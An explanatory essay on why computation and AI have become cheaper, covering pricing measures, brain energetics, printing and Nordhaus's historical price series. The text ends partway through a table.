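# The Falling Cost of Computation and Intelligence: Trends, Explanations and Long-Run Implications

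## What it means for computation or intelligence to get cheaper

Computation means turning one set of symbols into another by fixed rules, as in adding up a ledger or forecasting the weather. For most of history, people did it by hand. Machines now do nearly all of it, and in the past few years they have also begun to do work that used to require trained people, such as writing software or answering graduate-level physics questions. Both kinds of work now cost far less than they did. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates that the price of a calculation fell about seven trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, after adjusting for inflation. The record for artificial intelligence (AI) is much shorter, but the fall has been steeper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the cost of a given level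 of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Nordhaus measured the price of an arithmetic step, while Roodman measured the price of a test score. Treating prices like these as the same causes much confusion.

### The parts of a cost

What a buyer pays to have a machine do a task is the product of three numbers:

cost of a task = operations needed × cost per operation × seller's margin

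An operation is one elementary arithmetic step of a computer, called a FLOP when the numbers have decimal fractions. The cost per operation includes energy, upkeep and the cost of the hardware spread over its working life. The margin here is the number by which the seller multiplies that cost to set the price. At a margin of 1, the seller charges exactly what the operations cost; at 1.5, the seller charges 50% more; and below 1, the seller loses money on every sale.

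A made-up example shows how the parts combine. Suppose a task needs a million billion operations, and a machine that performs that many per second costs $3.60 an hour to own, power and maintain. The task costs 0.1 cents to run, and if the seller charges twice that, a margin of 2, the buyer pays 0.2 cents. Then a programmer halves the operations the task needs, the next machine does twice the work for the same $3.60, and a competitor pushes the margin down to 1.5. The buyer now pays 0.0375 cents, less than a fifth of the original price, although no single part fell by more than half.

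Later sections cover the price of a calculation since 1850, the reasons hardware gets cheaper, and the algorithms that reduce the number of operations a task needs. The margin comes up again in the discussion of the price of AI.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the observed fall in AI prices and tries to separate the effects of profit margins, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. To remove the effect of margins, it looks at open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Sellers who all offer the same model have little room for a markup. The paper then divides by the fall in hardware prices and attributes the rest to algorithmic progress. The method is sensible, but its estimate of algorithmic progress includes any errors in the adjustments for margins and hardware prices.

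The seller's margin is the hardest part of a price to see from outside. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the list prices of large models and found that models needing similar amounts of computation per unit of text can have different prices, because list prices also reflect factors such as spare capacity and market positioning. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, about a month after announcing it. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, pointed to pressure from cheap rivals such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Lower serving costs may also have contributed, but the price alone doesn't show how much. Anthropic was more open about its reasons in September, when it attributed the lower price of Claude Opus 5.5 to the smaller amount of computing needed to run it.

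The identity has no separate term for the large expense of training, the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. As Epoch AI noted, inference costs recur with every use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all uses. The developer has to recover the training cost from its margin on inference, so it can have a high margin and still make no profit.

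### Four different prices

The price per operation is the oldest and cleanest measure. Nordhaus defined one unit of computer power as the hand calculation speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. Engineers often quote the inverse, price-performance, which is how much computing speed a dollar of hardware buys.

AI companies usually list their prices per token. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models, the systems behind chatbots, read and write. iAfrica's *What AI really costs after the pilot* gives a rule of thumb of about three quarters of a word per token. Companies charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (what the model writes) than for input (what the user sends). Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic charged $8 for input and $40 for output for its top model,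 Claude Fable 5.2, while OpenAI charged $0.10 and $0.50 for the small GPT-6 Luna.

Providers often charge a third rate for cached text, which the model has already processed earlier in the same conversation. An AI agent that writes software rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and Woolf put cached text at 96 to 99% of its token spending. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the cache rate from $1 to $0.25 and left input and output prices unchanged. Woolf estimated that this lowered the cost of using the model by 70 to 75%, but an index of input and output prices would have shown no change. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) makes the general point that no single token price captures all activity.

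Even a well-measured token price doesn't show what a task costs, because the number of tokens the task uses can change. A task that uses 2 million tokens at $5 per million costs $10. If the price halves to $2.50 per million but the task now uses three times as many tokens, it costs 6 × $2.50, or $15. A threefold rise in use is plausible. The research firm Gartner estimated that agents use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot, according to iAfrica.

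Reasoning models are a large part of why a model with a lower price per token can cost more to use. Their developers train them to write out long intermediate steps before answering, and the buyer pays for those steps as output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, gave one probability problem to two such models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 tokens and Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced 12,335, and both reached the right answer. Flash cost $3 per million output tokens against $14 for GPT-5.2, yet its answer cost about two and a half times as much. Across eight models and nine sets of tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more to use in 21.8% of comparisons. In a later count, reported in Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*, the share was 32%. The same article described a prompt on which Flash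 used $14 of tokens and failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a higher list price, succeeded for $1.

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which sometimes cancelled out the open-weight models' lower price per token.

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a given level of performance. To track it, a researcher chooses a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models) and finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date. Epoch AI did this for the 86% that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In March 2023, the cheapest model with that score cost $37.50 per million tokens. By November, GPT-4 Turbo had lowered the price to $15, and in February 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered it to $0.18. The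 price fell because newer products displaced older ones, so an index that follows each product's own price misses most of the fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) showed this for AI services.

Epoch AI's series is in dollars per token, so it leaves out any growth in the number of tokens a model needs. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark, which is closer to the price of doing the work.

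The frontier price is the price of using the best system available at a given date. It can rise while the fixed-capability price falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that this happened between April 2024 and November 2025, measuring price as the cost of running a whole benchmark. The best models have recently become cheaper per token, however. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, the lead economist of Ramp, an expense management platform, says that people are still buying the best models and that these are getting very cheap.

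Even insiders mix up these prices. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which is a claim about a fixed-capability price. His evidence, in the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, was a roughly 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. These are two different models, so the comparison does not hold capability fixed. The figure also looks odd, because Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o at $7.50, a fivefold drop. A ratio near 150 fits a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, at $0.26.

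### Intelligence has no unit

Whether GPT-4o mini offered the same intelligence as GPT-4 for 1/144 of the price depends on the test. It scored 48% against GPT-4's 23% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems in Epoch AI's data, but fell short of GPT-4's 86% on MMLU. There is no neutral scale that would settle the question.

Altman has also spoken of the falling cost of "each unit of intelligence", in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported. Engineers can agree on how many operations a machine performs, but intelligence has no comparable unit. Tokens are not a good substitute. *The Price of Thought* (2026), a study of AI trading, warned against comparing different providers' token counts as if they were identical units of cognition. Altman's essay does offer a formula, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But if that is right,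 each further step up the scale takes a fixed multiple of the resources needed for the step before, so "the cost of a unit" is meaningful only if the step is specified.

Economists therefore price intelligence through tasks, though this loses some information. Benchmarks rarely include tasks in proportion to what people need done. Nordhaus criticized the standard test suite for personal computers because it gave no weight to the economic importance of its different programs. Tasks that no machine could do at the start of the period also have no starting price. An ideal index would use the lowest price at which nobody would have bought them, but nobody has recorded that price, so the figures tend to leave out the arrival of a wholly new ability.

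Benchmarks can rank models consistently without giving a firm basis for saying how much better one model is than another, and the estimated rate of price decline depends on the size of that difference. Zhu estimated one capability number per model from thousands of benchmark results and used it to adjust prices for quality. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that their questions had leaked into models' training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order). But under two of the three statistical treatments, it lowered the estimated yearly fall in price by 0.40 to 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, which is large compared with the study's main estimate of 0.51.

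### Goods or hours of work

The value of money changes over long periods. There are two common ways to correct for this, both called deflating, and they give different answers. One is to divide the cost by consumer prices or, as Nordhaus did, by a price index for the whole economy. The other is to divide it by wages.

Suppose a calculation cost $100 when an hour's work paid $1. Much later it costs $50, consumer prices have risen fivefold, and wages have risen twentyfold. Measured in goods, the calculation's price has fallen tenfold, because $50 now buys what $10 used to buy. Measured in work, it has fallen fortyfold, from 100 hours' pay to two and a half. The second fall is four times the first because an hour's pay now buys four times as much.

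In Nordhaus's series, the cost of computation fell 7.1 trillion-fold relative to prices and 73 trillion-fold relative to wages. He gave two reasons for using wages. First, they show the relative price of labour and computation, two inputs an employer can choose between. Second, a general price index already includes computers, so dividing by it partly compares the price of computing with itself. Measuring against wages also keeps the baseline fixed, because a million of his units of hand calculation take 278 hours in any century.

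The best deflator depends on the question. Measuring a price in hours of pay helps show whether a machine will undercut a clerk, while measuring it in goods shows what a household gives up to buy a computer. For recent AI prices the choice hardly matters, because a few per cent of inflation is tiny compared with a 13-fold fall.

### Ways of stating a rate

Authors state rates of change as percentages, multiples or halving times, so the same rate can look very different from one source to another. If a price falls by a factor of F each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln F months, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a tenfold yearly fall, the halving time is 12 × 0.693 / 2.303, or 3.6 months. The same formula gives the doubling time of a quantity that grows by a factor of F each year.

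| Rate as stated | Factor per year | Fall in price over a year | Logarithmic rate | Time to halve the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls 40% a year | 1.67 | 40% | 0.51 | 16 months |
| Price-performance gains 49% a year | 1.49 | 33% | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Price halves every 18 months | 1.59 | 37% | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Price falls tenfold a year | 10 | 90% | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| Price falls 47% a quarter | 12.7 | 92% | 2.54 | 3.3 months |

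Percentages are misleading for large price falls. A tenfold yearly fall is a 90% fall and a 13-fold one is 92%, so the two look almost the same. Also, if a dollar buys 49% more, the price has fallen by 33%, not 49%, because it is now 1/1.49 of what it was.

The logarithmic rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. For small changes it is nearly the same as the ordinary percentage, so 3% a year is about 0.03. The two differ more for large changes, so a doubling, or 100% growth, has a logarithmic rate of 0.693. Nordhaus used this form to avoid the numerical problems that come with high growth rates. It also treats rises and falls symmetrically, so a halving has a rate of −0.693.

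Logarithms also let us add successive changes. Between August and September 2026, the input price of OpenAI's Sol models fell from $5 to $4 and then to $2. The cuts were 20% and 50%, but the total cut was 60%, not 70%. The logarithmic declines were 0.22 and 0.69, which sum to 0.92 when added before rounding, or a factor of 2.5. Likewise, in the cost identity, the logarithmic rate at which a task gets cheaper is the sum of the rates of decline in operations needed, cost per operation and margin.

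Comparisons of how fast technologies get cheaper only make sense on a logarithmic scale. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, wrote that AI has been getting cheaper 54 times faster than electricity did in the century up to 1973. The price of AI has been falling by a factor of 13 each year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 13, which is 2.56, by 54 gives 0.047, so electricity got between 4 and 5% cheaper each year, which is plausible. Dividing 13 itself by 54 gives about a quarter, which would mean that electricity quadrupled in price every year.

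## What thinking cost before machines: brains, language and print

Before machines could do any thinking, food powered all of it. Resources were needed both to run a brain and to pass knowledge from one brain to another. Biologists have measured the brain's energy use fairly well in living animals. The price of books is the best long record of the resources needed to pass knowledge on.

### The energy budget of a neuron

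Biologists long assumed that larger brains have larger neurons, the cells that carry signals, and that each larger neuron uses more energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, tested this in three rodent and three primate species for which both energy use and neuron counts were available. Other laboratories had measured how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, a gram of brain takes up in awake, resting animals. Her own group had counted neurons by breaking brains down in detergent and counting the cell nuclei in the resulting liquid.

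| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons | Glucose per gram (micromoles a minute) | Glucose per neuron (billionths of a micromole a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 | 71 million | 0.89 | 5.20 |
| Rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 0.68 | 6.10 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 | 472 million | 0.60 | 7.05 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 0.36 | 4.93 |
| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 0.44 | 6.00 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 0.31 | 5.44 |

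The number of neurons varies 1,213-fold across the six species, but the glucose each neuron uses varies only 1.4-fold and shows no trend with brain size. A human neuron uses about 5% more glucose than a mouse neuron. The choice of unit matters as much as it does for AI prices. Per gram, the human brain looks almost three times as efficient as the mouse brain, but only because each gram holds a third as many neurons.

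Herculano-Houzel calculated from the average across species that a mammal's brain needs about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day for every billion neurons. For the human brain's 86 billion neurons, that comes to 516 kcal a day. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the brain's predicted power use is 516 × 4,184 / 86,400, or about 25 watts. The glucose use that other laboratories measured in people is about 6% lower, which gives 23.5 watts.

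The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. Herculano-Houzel attributes this simply to its large number of neurons. Primates fit neurons into much less space than rodents do. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. Primate evolution therefore greatly reduced the weight and volume per neuron, but these data show no reduction in energy per neuron.

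A correlation test on only six species can miss a moderate trend, so the narrow range is better evidence for a fixed energy budget per neuron than the lack of a significant correlation. Glucose use per neuron also varies widely within each brain. A neuron in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does most of what we call thinking, uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement and holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. The whole-brain average is still useful for comparing species because the ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons is fairly constant across most mammals. It would probably be misleading for elephants, which have 97% of their neurons in the cerebellum.

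The brain uses 25 watts, and while a person is awake this depends little on what they are doing. Herculano-Houzel cites experiments in which visual stimulation raised energy production in the visual cortex by only 8 to 12%, and touch raised metabolism in the corresponding area by 5%. Anaesthesia deep enough to cause unconsciousness, however, cuts the brain's fuel use by about 45%. An hour of hard thought therefore uses little more energy than an idle hour.

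### Did neurons ever get cheaper?

Bird neurons can run on less energy than mammalian neurons. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, measured glucose use in the pigeon brain with a radioactive tracer and a PET scanner. In awake birds, each neuron used 1.86 billionths of a micromole of glucose a minute, about a third of the mammalian average. (The abstract prints millimoles, but the comparison only works in micromoles.) At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need only 8 watts.

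This helps to explain how small animals can support so many neurons. A macaw's 20-gram brain holds as many as a squirrel monkey's 30-gram brain, according to Scientific American's report on the pigeon work. Bird neurons' smaller size accounts for part of the energy saving, but von Eugen said in *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022) that the difference is too large for size alone to explain. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) suggests that birds' body temperature also plays a part, along with factors not yet identified.

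The pigeon result compares two living branches of the family tree, so it doesn't show that neurons came to use less energy over time. Nobody can measure the glucose use of the ancestor that birds and mammals shared more than 300 million years ago. Bird neurons may have evolved to use less glucose, or mammal neurons may have evolved to use more. Data from a single species also can't show that all birds use as little glucose per neuron.

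Among mammals, the best candidates for an energy saving are some features of human neurons. Szegedi, Douida and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, review a type of neuron that inhibits its neighbours by firing very rapidly, which uses a lot of energy. A neuron signals by letting charged atoms (ions) flow across its membrane, then uses energy to pump them back. The human cells leak fewer ions at rest than the same cells in rodents and need a smaller current to fire. Fatty insulation called myelin, which speeds up signals and reduces the energy they use, covers parts of the axon, or output fibre, in 60 to 80% of the human cells but only 25 to 40% of the mouse cells. The human cells also have fewer branches for receiving signals, so they have less membrane to maintain.

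All this should save energy, but the review infers the savings from the properties of the cells, and nobody has measured lower energy use per cell. Human neurons of this type are also larger than rodent ones and send signals over longer distances, which increases their energy use. The savings may only offset that increase, which would fit Herculano-Houzel's finding that an average human neuron uses about as much energy as a mouse neuron.

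Some fossil evidence suggests that the brain came to use more energy for its size during human evolution. The holes through which arteries enter the skull survive in fossils, so researchers can use their size to estimate blood flow to the brain. *From fossils to mind* (de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that found that this blood flow rose faster than brain volume in hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. But blood flow is an indirect measure of energy use, and a fossil skull doesn't show how many neurons it held.

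One reason mammals haven't evolved neurons that use less energy may be that the obvious way to save it, thinner wiring, has nearly reached its limit. Simon Laughlin, a Cambridge neuroscientist interviewed by Scientific American, calculated with colleagues that axons, the neurons' wiring, become too noisy to be useful at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The proteins that let ions through open and shut at random, and an axon that thin has so few of them that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Pigeon neurons show that living cells can use less energy than mammalian neurons do, but mammals can't match them just by thinning their axons.

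### How a costly brain became affordable

If neurons didn't get cheaper, our ancestors had to spend less energy on something else or find more food. Anthropologists have proposed both.

Aiello and Wheeler's expensive-tissue hypothesis (1995) holds that a smaller gut freed energy for a larger human brain. Digestive tissue, like the brain, uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is small for a primate of our size. The hypothesis predicts that species with relatively large brains have relatively small guts. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) describes the most direct test, in which Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, after correcting for body fat. They found no trade-off between the size of the brain and that of the gut, heart, lungs, kidneys, spleen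 or liver.

The hypothesis therefore fails as a general rule for mammals. It may still be true of humans, whose guts could have shrunk as their brains grew, but a comparison across species can't show what happened in one lineage. A higher overall metabolism doesn't seem to be a general explanation either. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* reports limited evidence for any link between relative brain size and metabolic rate within mammals or within birds.

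The other approach starts from the food supply. Herculano-Houzel estimated that an orangutan has about 30 billion neurons, which need 180 kcal a day. Orangutans spend four to five hours a day feeding, and they still lose weight in months when fruit is scarce. A hominin with twice as many neurons would have needed another 180 kcal a day. In later work with Fonseca-Azevedo, she calculated that early hominins living on raw food would have needed to forage for more than nine hours a day. Cooking made it possible to get enough energy in less time, because cooked food is quicker to eat and easier to digest. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham has made a similar argument.

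Cornélio and colleagues challenged three predictions of the hypothesis that cooking made large brains possible: that raw food couldn't support such brains, that hominins controlled fire by the time their brains expanded, and that cooked food yields more energy than raw food.

They began with the arithmetic. Their model of the energy a hominin needs is:

kcal per day = 103 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

M is the mass of the body without the brain, in kilograms, and N is the number of neurons in billions. For a 70-kilogram adult with 86 billion neurons, the body needs about 2,450 kcal a day and the brain 516. That adult has to forage for 12 hours a day if an hour yields 250 kcal, roughly what the earlier model assumed, and for six hours if it yields 500 kcal. The number of neurons matters much less than the yield per hour, and also less than the size of the body. In their model, a gorilla weighing 100 kilograms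 rather than 110 could support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion on the same food.

The formula counts the brain's energy twice, since the 103 comes from whole-body figures for living people, so it probably overstates the hours. That error works against the conclusion of Cornélio and colleagues. Their evidence for a high yield is weaker. They cite foragers such as the Hadza of Tanzania, who obtain 2,140 to 3,000 kcal in three to five hours. But modern foragers cook and have much better tools than early hominins did, so we can't infer from their returns what a hominin could get from raw food.

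The fossils are a harder problem for the cooking hypothesis. Cornélio and colleagues plotted the largest known brain volume of each hominin species against the date when it appeared, and a straight line explained 80% of the variation over the last four million years. Adding the evidence for fire didn't improve the fit. The oldest site where they found a clear link between fire and human activity, Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, is about 790,000 years old. But 1.5 million years ago, some members of *Homo erectus* already had brains of 1,030 cubic centimetres, about twice the size of the largest *Australopithecus* brains. Unless traces of much older hearths have disappeared, which is possible, cooking came too late to start the expansion. It could still have helped to supply the energy for the last few hundred cubic centimetres of growth to modern brain size.

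Finally, Cornélio and colleagues fed mice either raw or roasted beef for four days. Both groups' weights changed by similar amounts, and the mice on roasted beef ate slightly more. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, Carmody and colleagues found that cooking increased the energy mice got from meat and tubers. Two short, conflicting mouse experiments are weak evidence either way, and the newer one didn't test tubers, where cooking may matter more. Cornélio and colleagues prefer an older explanation, that hominins got more energy per hour by eating meat and seeds and by using stone tools to process food. This explanation fits the dates better but is harder to test.

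Whichever explanation is right, food came to take fewer hours of work to obtain. Feeding a human brain takes two hours of foraging a day at 250 kcal an hour, but only half an hour at 1,000 kcal an hour. The brain still needed about as many calories as before, so how much its running cost fell depends on whether we measure it in calories or hours. The choice of measure matters in the same way for Nordhaus's two ways of deflating the price of a calculation.

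### Copying what one brain has learned

An animal that learns only from its own experience has to make every discovery itself. Language and teaching let others skip most of that work. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one person needs 1,000 hours to work out how to build a seagoing canoe, and a pupil can learn it in 50. If ten people end up with the skill, it has taken an average of about 1,000/10 + 50, or 150 hours each. If 1,000 people do, the average is about 51 hours. As more people share the skill, the discovery time per person shrinks towards zero, leaving mainly the time spent learning, which better language and teaching also reduce.

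Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich built a theory of invention on this kind of sharing in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016). They argue that most inventions come from recombining existing ideas, small improvements and lucky accidents, and much less from the insights of exceptional individuals. In their account, a society's rate of innovation depends on how many people it connects, how accurately they learn from each other, and how much they differ in what they try. A larger network has more ideas to combine and more skilled people to copy, so a society can become more inventive as its network grows, even if no individual brain changes.

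Kline and Boyd (2010) counted the types of fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies at the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more types of tools, and more complex ones. But Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and only five and a half times as many types, so if the relationship is causal, the returns to population diminish steeply. The benefit of a large population is mainly that more people share each type.

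In the laboratory, researchers can vary group size directly. Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of two to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. Muthukrishna and colleagues had a chain of participants learn an image-editing task from the people before them. Skill improved over ten rounds when each learner could see the work of five predecessors, but not when each could see only one. Caldwell and Millen found no benefit from seeing more people's work in an experiment with paper aeroplanes. The effect may depend on the task being too hard to learn from a single example.

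Critics have mostly objected to applying these results to prehistory. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argued that the underlying models link population to technology only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with much of the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Collard and others have found that, among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population size does. It seems safe to accept that learning skills from others takes far less effort than rediscovering them, and that groups can lose skills when too few people hold them. The stronger claim, that population size sets the pace of invention, remains in dispute.

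### Writing and printing

Speech can pass on knowledge only while someone who has it is there to speak. Writing removed that limit, since a text can outlast its author and people who never met the author can learn from it. But a scribe had to write out every copy by hand. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019) reproduces data in which 200 pages cost weeks of wages before printing.

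Johannes Gutenberg changed this in Mainz in the middle of the 15th century. Printers in Europe already used carved wooden blocks. As AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* explains, Gutenberg's main advance was a hand mould for making metal letters, so printers no longer had to carve each page out of wood. They could set a page once and print hundreds of copies. As with the canoe, the large fixed cost, here of setting the type, is spread over more copies as the print run grows, until the cost of each copy is mostly paper and press time.

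The Venetian book trade shows how far the price of a single text could fall. Dondi (2020), in *From the Corpus Iuris to ‘psalterioli da puti’, on Parchment, Bound, Gilt*, gives prices for a medieval handbook on church services, the *Rationale divinorum officiorum*. In 1461, monks in Venice paid 18 ducats for a copy from Mainz. In the 1480s, a Venetian bookseller sold copies of a newer edition for 50 soldi. The price fell 45-fold at the exchange rate Dondi gives, 124 soldi to the ducat, or 25-fold using her own conversion of the 18 ducats to 1,240 soldi. It fell partly because the copy from Mainz was on parchment and the later ones were on paper.

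The same bookseller's ledger covers about 25,000 books over less than four years. Of 6,950 sales, 5,915 were for less than a ducat, and about 1,160 were for 10 soldi or less. Dondi uses these prices to argue that early printed books did not remain a luxury for the few, as is commonly believed. Ordinary shopkeepers couldn't afford a volume of Roman law, which they had little use for anyway, but they could buy a primer or a psalter.

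Book prices fell more slowly in broader price series than in Dondi's examples. Dittmar and Seabold, writing for LSE, found that prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or 1.7% a year after adjusting for content and for physical features such as illustrations and coloured ink. Over 100 years, prices would fall 11-fold at the first rate and 5.5-fold at the second. Dittmar (2011) reports in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, or about 2.2% a year, which is close to the later figures. Measured in wages, the price of 200 pages fell from weeks of pay to much less than a day's.

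These prices, like AI prices, include the seller's margin. Many towns had only one printer. Dittmar and Seabold found that when another printing firm entered a city's market, book prices there fell by 25%, so some of the fall in prices came from competition rather than cheaper technology. Transporting books between towns also remained expensive. Dittmar cites contracts from the late 1500s in which moving books about 360 kilometres added 20% to the price.

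Zhao, in *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550*, argues that printing encouraged shorter and simpler books for poorer and less educated readers, and that these new products may be its main contribution, rather than cheaper versions of medieval books. This is a good reason to distrust a simple average of book prices, and is probably why Dittmar and Seabold's adjusted series falls more slowly than the raw one. But Dondi's examples follow the same texts across editions, and those texts did become much cheaper.

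The effect of cheap copies on the wider economy is less certain. Dittmar found that European cities that had a press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one. He attributes the growth to skills and ideas that spread locally, which fits the collective-brain theory. Printers might have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz, which predicts how early a city got a press but not how fast it had grown before. However, Zhao, whose examples include Mainz, finds that measures of distance often produce falsely significant results, so printing may not account for the full 60%. Dittmar also notes that the economic historian Gregory Clark found no sign of an effect of printing on aggregate productivity.

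Before printing made copies cheap, the median professor at an Italian university earned the same as a skilled worker. Dittmar and Seabold found that professors' salaries rose sharply once printing spread, with the largest increases in scientific subjects such as medicine and astronomy. A good idea could now reach many more readers, but only a trained person could produce it.

Printing also reduced the work of some calculations. Printers across Europe published hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals between 1480 and 1550, and some of the manuals contained tables that simplified the calculation of interest, tariffs and transport costs. The historian Jochen Hoock, whom Dittmar quotes, compared them to pocket calculators with built-in routines. Someone did the sums once, and any merchant who owned the book could look up the answer. Merchants still had to work out by hand anything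 the tables didn't cover, and their brains needed as much energy as before printing.

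## The price of a calculation from 1850 to today

In 1850, people did sums by hand or paid a clerk to do them. Mechanical calculators existed, but Nordhaus estimates that makers had produced only about 160 of them by 1860. The first to sell in any numbers, the French arithmometer, was as big as an upright piano. Nordhaus tried a variant of it and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. By 1920, makers had produced a total of about 910,000 mechanical calculators.

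His study follows the price of a calculation from those clerks to the desktop computers of 2006, using prices and speeds for 253 devices.

### Putting a clerk and a computer on one scale

On Nordhaus's scale, hand arithmetic has a speed of one, so a machine rated at 1,000 does in a second what takes a person about 17 minutes. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he used different tests for different periods and linked them through reference machines. For example, the VAX 11-780, a computer of the late 1970s conventionally rated at one million instructions per second, scores about 150 million on his scale, so a machine ten times as fast scores about 1.5 billion.

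Up to about 1944, the test is simply how long an addition takes. Many of the early machines couldn't multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that their operators multiplied by adding repeatedly. The roboticist Hans Moravec devised a broader formula, which works for almost every computer since 1940:

computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The denominator is the average time per operation when a machine does seven additions for every multiplication. For a person working at Nordhaus's standard speeds, that is (7 × 7 + 80) / 8, or about 16 seconds. The numerator measures how much information each operation handles. It rises with the machine's memory and with its word length, the number of binary digits it processes at once. The formula uses the logarithm of memory, so doubling memory adds only one to the numerator.

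For computers from the Second World War to the early 1970s, Nordhaus mainly used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. Knight also gave machines credit for memory and word length, but he counted the time a machine spends getting data in and out, and he fitted the formula to the measured performance of real machines. For recent computers, Nordhaus used benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which measure how long a computer takes to run whole programs. The SPEC tests of 2000 included playing chess, compiling code and simulating a crash.

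Small errors at each link could add up over a trillion-fold change. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague, Ray Fair, time a Dell desktop computer on a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60. Moravec's formula put the Dell's performance at 470 billion times that of hand calculation, and the chained index put it at 410 billion times, close enough that the links seem sound. But the Dell added only about 22 billion times as fast as a person and multiplied about 130 billion times as fast. The rest of its score must come from the formula's allowance for memory and word length. For arithmetic alone, the total could reasonably be cut by about a factor of ten.

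### What an hour of machine time costs

To turn speed into a price, Nordhaus needed the cost of using a machine for an hour. He assumed that its owner gives up 10% of the purchase price a year in interest, loses another 10% a year as the machine depreciates, and uses it for 2,000 hours a year:

capital cost per hour = purchase price × (0.10 + 0.10) / 2,000

The price of a calculation can be estimated from what a computer costs per hour. The hourly cost of buying the machine is its purchase price divided by 10,000, so a $1,000 computer costs 10 cents an hour. Adding estimated operating costs and dividing by the number of calculations the machine does in an hour gives the price of one calculation.

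The depreciation rate of 10% a year looks too low for the period after the war. If new computers get 40% cheaper every year for the same performance, an old one loses value much faster than that. A higher rate would raise the estimated cost of post-war computing by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a trillion-fold fall.

Hand calculation has no capital cost, so its price is just the worker's wage. Nordhaus's starting price is $458 in 2006 dollars for a million calculations, which take 278 hours by hand, so the implied wage is $1.65 an hour.

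### Slow gains, then a break

The table shows the median machine of each period.

| Period | Speed (hand calculation = 1) | Cost of a million calculations (2006 dollars) | Working time that pays for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 | 278 hours |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 | 53 hours |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 | 31 hours |
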